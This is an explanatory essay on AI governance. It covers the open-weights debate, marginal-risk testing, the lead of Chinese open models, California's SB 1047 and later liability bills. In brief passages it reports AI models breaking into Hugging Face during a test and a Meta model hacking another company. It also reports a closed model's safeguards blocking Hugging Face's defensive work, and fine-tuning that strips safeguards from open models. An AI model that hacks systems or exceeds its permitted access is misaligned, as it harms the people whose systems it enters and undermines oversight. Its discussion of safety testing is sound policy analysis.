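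LeCun, who worked for Zuckerberg at the time, is more concerned with culture and politics. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thinks a few companies should not control what those assistants tell everyone. Ng worries more about the start-ups and researchers who build on other people's models. In October 2023 both men signed a statement, organised by Mozilla, that it is naive or worse to believe that only tight proprietary control of AI models can protect society.

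The French company Mistral also argued for open weights on grounds of national independence, because they let a European firm build on a model without relying on an American supplier. It released its first model in September 2023 by posting a download link with little else. Five months later it launched a more capable model, Mistral Large, as a closed service. Mistral needed revenue, and giving models away costs more for a company whose main product is the model than it did for Meta.

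Huang argued publicly for open models in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones. In his first post on X, he shared a letter that Nvidia had signed and wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", as The State of AI reported. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Meta and Mistral. The signatories argued that open weights let customers change supplier and use cheaper models for simpler jobs. They also argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered copies are hard to trace.

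Commercial interest explains some of this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had by then kept its newest model closed. Nvidia gains whenever other organisations buy chips to run their own models. Google and OpenAI, which signed a few days later, had less obvious reasons. But the signatories asked government to avoid "premature restrictions" without committing to anything themselves, so both companies could sign and still keep their best models closed.

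The comparison with open-source software is weaker than the signatories suggest. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can read the faulty line, fix it and share the fix. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and people who have downloaded a flawed model do not have to replace it. Still, safety researchers need models whose weights they can examine and change, and the experiment on Llama 2's safeguards would have been much harder without the weights.

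The argument that open weights help defenders has better support. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond with a closed commercial model, but its safeguards blocked them. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, they then turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The models that broke in were closed, so keeping their weights secret had not made them safe. This is only one case, and a closed developer could solve the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version. But the team needed help immediately, and got it only because Z.ai had published the model's weights.

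### The case against releasing the most capable models

Hinton has compared releasing large models' weights to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. Most criminals and terrorists could never afford to train a frontier model, but once somebody publishes the weights, they have to pay only for fine-tuning. Bengio has supported open science throughout his career and still favours openness for models without dangerous abilities. He objects to a company deciding alone to make an irreversible release that could harm people everywhere, and would leave that decision to public authorities.

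Amodei set out his own position in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter appeared. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but thought open weights could carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks because developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them. He also opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models. He argued that a ban would protect companies like his from competition without stopping an attack, because terrorists are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses it would restrict.

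He was more worried that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models, whether or not they published them. To prevent this, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Zuckerberg wants to keep the export controls but defends distillation, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe.

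The disagreement over misuse is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model, and the answer probably differs between fields. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the model to search their own code for the flaws an attacker would find, and they can repair many of them quickly. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. So a good argument for publishing a model skilled at finding software flaws may not justify publishing one skilled in virology.

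Zuckerberg responded to concerns about biological risks in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He proposed that governments control the physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and approve new treatments faster. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

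His point about materials is reasonable, since instructions alone do not make a weapon, but it is weaker if Amodei is right that the materials are easy to get. Waiting for harmful cases is a much worse plan for open weights than for a closed service, because even if Meta made its next release safer after an attack, people would still have the previous one.

### Marginal risk

Judging a release requires considering its marginal risk, the extra harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing, for each threat, how serious it already is, how well existing defences handle it, and how much an open model adds to it. They found that, for most kinds of misuse, research up to then could not establish how much an open model added. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg used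 a simple version of the idea, asking whether Llama could help someone do more harm than a quick web search would.

How much risk an open release adds depends on what it is compared with. A model that can correct a beginner's mistakes may add a great deal compared with a search engine. Compared with an equally capable closed model, the added risk comes from losing safeguards and monitoring. The release adds very little if an open model that is nearly as good is already available.

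OpenAI made two of these comparisons before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, because an attacker would do the same. It trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking puzzles for cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did.

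OpenAI's test is much better than questioning a model with its safeguards in place. But the company was testing its own product against its own threshold, and attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the release.

Small increases in risk can also add up if every developer compares its new model with the best open one already available. Ten releases in a row might each add a little, and the tenth might be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. A developer releasing the most capable open model also can't justify the release by pointing to existing open models, because none is as capable.

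Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data so that models never learned the subject. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without this filter. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biological-threat text, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood, and performed as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and filtering may work less well for larger ones that can infer what was left out.

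### How the companies changed course

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek let anyone use its weights for almost any purpose. LeCun saw this as a victory for open models over closed ones, not for China over the United States. At the end of the month Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing strategy was not its highest priority.

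By April OpenAI was asking developers what they wanted from its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. It published two gpt-oss models on 5 August, and two days later it launched GPT-5, a more capable model, as a closed service. Altman had therefore partly acted on his remark within about six months.

By contrast, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* that Zuckerberg now wanted Meta to choose carefully what it would open-source because of the risks of superintelligence. He had already said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible, so this was less of a reversal than it appeared. But the 2024 letter had given readers little reason to expect such a change soon.

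In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as Meta's first frontier model and its first without open weights. *Life After Llama*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, noted concern among developers who had built on Llama. They could keep the Llama models they had but had no right to a successor.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised to resume some open releases, and Meta published the first, Muse Glimmer, the same day. It is a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters and a permissive licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) reports that the essay came days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

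A much larger model followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta gave it extra safety training because outsiders could alter it, and said it had met the company's release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*. Zuckerberg had announced in August that Meta's independent directors would approve such criteria and review whether each release met them. This is a firmer check than the chief executive's judgement alone, though Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

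The licence for Muse Spark Open is narrower than the name suggests. Financial Express explained in *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* that a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model as an online service. DeepSeek sets no such limit. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta also kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed, and that its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons.

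| Company | Main language models with published weights | Main models launched as closed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Claude |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 (2019), gpt-oss (2025) | GPT-3 and its leading models since |
| Google | Gemma, a family of smaller models (from 2024) | Gemini |
| Meta | Llama (2023 to 2025), Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open (2026) | Muse Spark, Muse Wonder (2026) |
| xAI | Grok-1 (2024), Grok 2.5 (2025) | Grok 3, Grok 4 (2025) |
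| Mistral | Mistral 7B (2023) and many later models | Mistral Large (2024) |

Every American company in the table has kept its strongest current model closed, whatever its leaders have said about openness. OpenAI's stated position changed especially fast. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a concern about open weights. Within a week OpenAI had signed the industry letter, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign it.

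### The lead of Chinese open models

The most capable open models now come from China. When Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, its founder, Tang Jie, said the path to AGI "must never be enclosed by high walls" (quoted in Invezz, 2026). In an internal memo, he argued that security comes from broad participation and oversight. President Xi Jinping also called for open source and sharing at a conference in Shanghai that year (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Scientific American). But the government's support may have limits. Beijing was considering curbs on the country's best open models when Tang wrote the memo, according to *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* (The Next Web).

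Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to release weights. A foreign business that would not send its data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reported that in a week around the start of December 2026, Chinese developers' models produced 73% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, while American models produced 19%. But among consumers, American products accounted for 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter, according to an analysis that compared the two countries.

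How far open models trail closed ones affects both the benefits and the risks of releasing weights. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between its release and the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a broad index of tests.

| Open model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
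| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, November 2026) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open model, 337, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model was Amazon's first, Ergo, at 323. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap between open models and companies' private ones could be larger.

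Mozilla got a similar answer using a different measure. It used METR's estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a task takes a person. Open models trailed by about 4.4 months, and closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. The length of task that models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in under a year. Raschka's numbers give less reason to expect that, since the lag was already down to 71 days in 2024 and has gone up and down since.

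Neither study measured danger, but if tests show that a closed frontier model can help someone make a biological weapon, governments may have only two to six months before a model with similar abilities is free to download. In four months they could repair a good deal of software, but not develop and distribute a vaccine.

The lag also weakens the case for restricting only American releases. An American developer adds little risk by publishing a model less capable than Kimi, and a rule that binds only American developers would not cover the most capable open model.

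### The same tests for open and closed models

In the summer of 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed that a standards body test all frontier-class models in the same way, whether open or closed and whatever their country of origin. The body's board would include open-source representatives. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. In his July statement, Amodei endorsed the principle of testing open and closed models alike. He wanted testing to show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on safer ways to train open models.

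A fair rule would set the same limit on danger for open and closed models but require more testing of open ones. Testers can examine a closed model together with the safeguards its users will face. For an open model, they need to examine what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to do so before release, because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards.

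Hassabis would define "frontier-class" by scores on a list of benchmarks, which the body would update as capabilities advance. If the required score rises with the best closed models, an open model four months behind might be exempt from the tests, even though it can do what worried the testers four months earlier. The body could prevent this by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability.

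Fine-tuning raises the question of who must have a model tested again. In December 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the costs of Amodei's latest proposals would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses make. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts this objection with safety advocates' long-standing worry about small models that anyone can download and customise. Hassabis did not say whether a company that alters an approved open model would need new approval. People had also disagreed about responsibility for altered copies in the debate over SB 1047, California's 2024 liability bill.

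A national rule has limited reach. Hassabis would eventually require models to pass tests before anyone could deploy them in the American market. That requirement could keep a foreign open model out of American cloud services, but it could not stop a criminal from downloading the weights from a server abroad. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China has reason to fear them too.

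### Access to a service and possession of the weights

Leaders on both sides of the dispute say they want to spread power. In OpenAI's April 2026 principles, Altman rejected a future where a few companies control superintelligence, and set the goal of putting general AI in as many people's hands as possible. OpenAI does this mainly through a closed service. Zuckerberg also plans to reach billions of people through a service, with free versions and extra computing power priced by auction. He asks readers to imagine a world where one person has a superintelligent lawyer, and then one where everyone does.

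A closed model can be available to everyone, but the company that runs it can change it for all users at once, raise its price or refuse a customer, and a government can order the company to do so. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. Foreign companies that relied on those models had no say, but a company that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have kept using it whatever the US or Chinese government decided. Hugging Face's staff had a similar experience on a smaller scale when a closed model's safeguards stopped their work.

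Having a model's weights gives people more power than using a closed service does, but fewer people can make use of them. Muse Spark Open can run on two linked Apple computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which a small firm might buy but most households would not. For someone with only a phone, a free closed service is more useful. The owner of a large data centre can also run thousands of copies of the same model at once. Zuckerberg relies on this inequality when he argues that police and armies will stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power to run the same models. By that reasoning, equal access to a model does not give people equal power, and large companies would keep much of their advantage over individuals.

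His plan for a fully private mode would make a closed service more like an open model, because Meta could not see what users do. Users would have less to fear from the company, but Meta could no longer watch for someone planning an attack, and being able to do so is one of the main safety arguments for keeping a model closed. Meta could still update or withdraw the model.

Even when a model's weights are open, whoever can afford to train the next model also decides whether to release it. Developers had built on Llama when Meta launched Muse Spark without the weights, and users of Chinese models could be in the same position if Beijing imposes the curbs it has considered.

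## 2024 to 2026: liability for harm, from California's SB 1047 onward

Someone may use an AI model to do great damage whether its developer sells access or gives away the weights, and the victims will want compensation. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to hold the largest developers responsible for the worst cases. Most of the leading companies took a public position on it. The California legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

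### Negligence and strict liability

California's Civil Code already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of SB 1047. A victim who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. A developer that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, even if the harm is severe.

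Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to companies that sell defective products. The victim must still show that the activity or the defect caused the injury. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI model counts as a product.

Under negligence, a developer would have to take only the precautions a court would consider reasonable, though these are harder to work out for AI than for most industries because there is little settled practice to compare with. Under strict liability, it would also pay for accidents that reasonable precautions could not have prevented, so it would have a reason to look for better precautions or to hold back a model whose risks it could not reduce. But it might owe enormous sums for crimes it had no way to stop, and few companies would publish model weights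 under that rule.

### What the bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result as a new model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but it could adjust the dollar thresholds only for inflation.

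The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
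- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, a simple version of the marginal-risk test that people were applying to open weights.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol was a plan for testing the model and managing its risks, much like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety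 incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. They could not punish employees for telling the state about dangers.

Open-weight developers did not have to be able to switch off copies that other people had downloaded, but their tests had to account for what outsiders could do to the model after release, including removing its safeguards. The Llama 2 experiment had shown that removing safeguards was cheap, so an open model with dangerous abilities would have had trouble meeting the standard.

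The Attorney General would have enforced these duties in court. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. The Attorney General could also seek damages, or a court order before any harm had occurred. The bill gave victims no new right to sue but left their existing rights in place.

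To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors would be conclusive. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability under the bill to customers.

### How the bill changed between drafts

The March 2024 draft covered more models because it included those that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. It also exempted a developer from most of the duties if the developer determined that its model had no hazardous capability. In June the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing this exemption and requiring independent audits from 2028. The final bill brought the audits forward to 2026.

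The largest changes came in mid-August, and most of them helped developers. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main ones. Legislators dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave some of its work to an existing agency. They also removed the criminal penalty for lying to the state about a model. A letter circulated by the start-up investor Y Combinator had claimed, on the basis of that penalty, that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener had called the claim false.

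The new legal standard mattered most for liability. Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not create unreasonable risks, which some developers could read as a demand for a guarantee. The amended bill required "reasonable care", the test courts already use for negligence. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains this as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reported that the amendments also limited most of the Attorney General's lawsuits to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

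After these changes, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups still asked the governor for a veto, partly on the grounds that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". That phrase describes strict liability, which the bill did not create. Their worry about uncertainty was more justified, since nobody could predict what a jury would consider reasonable care for a technology this new.

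### Anthropic's two letters

Many of the August amendments followed a 23 July letter in which Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators changed it substantially. Anthropic agreed that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it opposed letting the state sue over the content of a safety plan before any harm had occurred. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had revealed many ambiguities, so it thought regulators might well require the wrong precautions.

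It proposed deterrence instead. Each large developer would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but could decide what the plan contained. If a shortcoming in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer is not to blame if a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because it has no realistic way to prevent this. An AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable measures against them. The argument is weaker for models with open weights, because other people can undo that training.

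Anthropic also thought deterrence should appeal to people who doubted the risks, because it would let them forgo precautions "at their own peril". But the public would also be in danger, and a developer that thinks a catastrophe impossible will not spend much to avoid liability for one. According to The Nation (2024), Wiener welcomed most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. The magazine also relayed a report that the letter had disappointed safety groups, which had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight.

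Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The company got the reasonable-care factors and the removal of the new regulator and the perjury provision. It did not get the deadline for reporting incidents extended from 72 hours to 15 days, or the removal of rules requiring cloud-computing companies to check the identity of large customers.

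On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. Amodei, who signed the letter, thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that the company was not certain. He still worried that the state could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that badly written audit rules could distract from safety. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, counts the letter as support, though it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

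Amodei also wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry knew which practices worked. He considered a state law only because he thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

### The other companies and the researchers

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter (OpenAI, 2024) that the federal government should regulate frontier models because their implications for national security were so large. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear threats and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. He did not object specifically to the liability provisions.

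OpenAI was consistent in wanting the federal government to act, since Altman had asked for a federal licensing agency the year before. But Congress had not created one. Kwon pointed to voluntary commitments and to bills on research and testing, none of which would have made a developer pay for a catastrophe.

Google told legislators that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to CalMatters (2024). In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained that the bill would impose a duty to meet standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for everything other people did with them. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover start-ups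 or ban open releases.

Both sides had a point, because a start-up would rarely spend $100 million on training, but many start-ups build on models from companies that do, and those companies might have stopped publishing weights. In a joint letter, Mozilla (2024), Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI wanted responsibility to reflect each party's ability to cause or prevent harm. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese open models took the lead even though the bill failed.

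LeCun and Ng both opposed the bill. They still wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, and they thought no developer of a general-purpose technology could guarantee that nobody would misuse it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, feared the bill would harm academic research and open-source projects. The change to a reasonable care standard answered part of LeCun and Ng's criticism, because developers no longer had to guarantee anything, but it did not settle whether the law should regulate developers or users.

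The newsletter Transformer noted in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* that all the major AI companies were either lobbying against the bill or belonged to trade groups that were. Membership does not prove that a company agreed with its trade group, but this pattern makes it hard to believe the claim that market leaders wanted the bill to keep out competitors.

Unlike the other company leaders, Musk said California should probably pass the bill, though he called it a tough decision. The bill would have applied to xAI as well.

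Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig supported SB 1047 more firmly. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it the "bare minimum". They pointed out that developers would assess their own risks, would need no licence, and would not face strict liability. They also argued that companies that dismissed the risks as science fiction should have no objection to being accountable for them. This is a good answer to companies that object only to paying for catastrophes, but it does not address the cost of audits and reports, which companies would pay even if nothing went wrong.

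### The veto

The California Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

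The first objection was partly right. The state agency could lower the bill's computing threshold but not its $100 million cost floor, so a dangerous model that cost less than that to train would not have been covered. But this was a reason to cover more models, and the floor was meant to protect the small developers that other critics worried about. The objection about high-risk settings fits a hiring tool better than a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the danger of such a model comes from what it can do, whoever first deploys it.

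Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, which contradicted OpenAI's main argument. He did not criticise the liability provisions.

OpenAI thanked Newsom and offered to work with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office. Gary Marcus, who had asked the US Senate for safety reviews in 2023, told KQED that amendments had already left the bill mostly symbolic. He thought Silicon Valley could conclude from the veto that probably nobody would make it repair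 the damage it caused.

### A shield in Illinois

California's next law, in 2025, was mainly about disclosure. The argument over liability resumed in Illinois, where State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). To qualify, the developer would also have to publish safety and transparency reports.

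The word "recklessly" in SB 3444 would have removed ordinary negligence claims for the largest disasters. Negligence means failing to take a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Recklessness is much harder for victims to prove, because it usually means knowing about a serious danger and going ahead anyway.

According to BillTrack50, which tracks state legislation, a developer could also meet the safety and reporting requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security rules or by making a suitable agreement with a US federal agency. The Illinois law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

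Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill. OpenAI had previously told California to leave frontier models to the federal government. Its support looks like only a partial reversal, because the bill provides for federal law to take over, but OpenAI still accepted a state law on frontier safety once the law offered protection from lawsuits.

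There is a reasonable case for some kind of liability shield. After a disaster, a jury can easily find one more test that the developer should have run. A company that knows what it must do to avoid liability may invest more in doing it, and smaller firms may find insurance easier to get. But the case is strongest when the law requires good precautions in return. Requiring developers to publish a plan informs the public but does not ensure that the plan is adequate.

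Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026). It would have required public safety and child-protection plans and a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because its approach to corporate liability was so weak.

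In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed another bill, SB 315, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Amodei's position in November 2026

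That November, Amodei wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation" should not protect a company from lawsuits. His essay (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law, and in a passage that thezvi quotes, he insists that the law should not weaken existing liability. He wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He also disagrees with people who think that liability alone can ensure safety.

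This is a negligence standard, not strict liability. It is close to what Anthropic wanted in 2024, when it proposed that the quality of a safety plan should count as evidence of care. Amodei's view of rules that apply before any harm occurs has changed. Anthropic then wanted the state to leave the content of safety plans to the companies, while Amodei now wants binding requirements, including testing and auditing. His 2024 letter, written just over two years earlier, had anticipated this change.

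### Who would pay for a loss of $600 million

Suppose criminals use a model to attack a regional electricity network. The attack causes $600 million in damage to the utility's equipment, nobody is hurt, and the police never find the attackers. The computing power used to train the model cost $200 million. The developer had published a safety protocol but carelessly skipped one of its tests before release, and that test would have revealed the danger.

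Under ordinary negligence, the utility could sue the developer and use the skipped test as evidence. The developer would argue that the criminals caused the loss, and the court would have to decide whether such an attack was foreseeable. Suppose the utility wins, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the attackers, 25% to the developer, and 15% to the utility for poor security. The utility can't recover its own share, which leaves $510 million. In California, the developer could have to pay all of that, because each defendant there is responsible for the whole economic loss and the attackers can't pay. In a state where defendants pay only their own shares, the developer would owe $150 million. Businesses that lost trade during the blackout but suffered no other harm would probably get nothing, since courts rarely compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

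Under SB 1047, the utility would have kept its claim and could have used a published protocol and audit report in court. The loss would have counted as critical harm if the model had carried out the attack or given precise instructions for it. The Attorney General could then have sought a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation, payable to a state fund, not the utility. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, but the bill did not specify how these would relate to the utility's own lawsuit.

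Now suppose a state had a liability shield with the conditions in SB 3444, and the shield covered a loss of this size. If the developer had published the required reports, the utility would have to prove recklessness. Skipping a test by mistake would probably not count as recklessness, so the utility, its insurers and eventually its customers would bear the whole $600 million.

| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless | Developer was reckless |
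|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Pays nothing | $510 million in California; $150 million where each defendant pays only its share | At least as much, and possibly punitive damages |
| SB 1047 | Pays nothing | $510 million, plus a penalty of up to $20 million and possibly other damages | The same, and possibly punitive damages |
| Shield | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Loses the shield, so ordinary negligence applies |

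Strict liability, if it applied, could make even a careful developer pay for harm. The shield covers only critical harms, so a careless developer could owe compensation for a $5 million accident but nothing for a $600 million one.

In this example, the penalty under SB 1047 is small compared with the compensation, so most of the pressure on the developer would come from ordinary negligence law. That pressure weakens as the possible loss grows, because a developer worth $50 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage and has little financial reason to care about the other $450 billion. Regulation before release matters most for disasters of that size, which is a good reason to agree with Amodei that liability alone is not enough.

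## 2025: disclosure laws and whether states may regulate

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics what California should do instead. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's leaders. The group recommended "trust but verify". In 2025 Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on its work. The bill let developers choose their own precautions but required them to publish what they chose. Most of the companies that had fought his first bill eventually accepted this one.

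### Why disclosure came first

Amodei gave his fullest account of the reasoning in June 2026, after he had moved on from it. He started from a worry Anthropic had raised about SB 1047, that a detailed law written too early would require the wrong precautions. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, a company may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy fairly easily, but a statute is much harder to correct.

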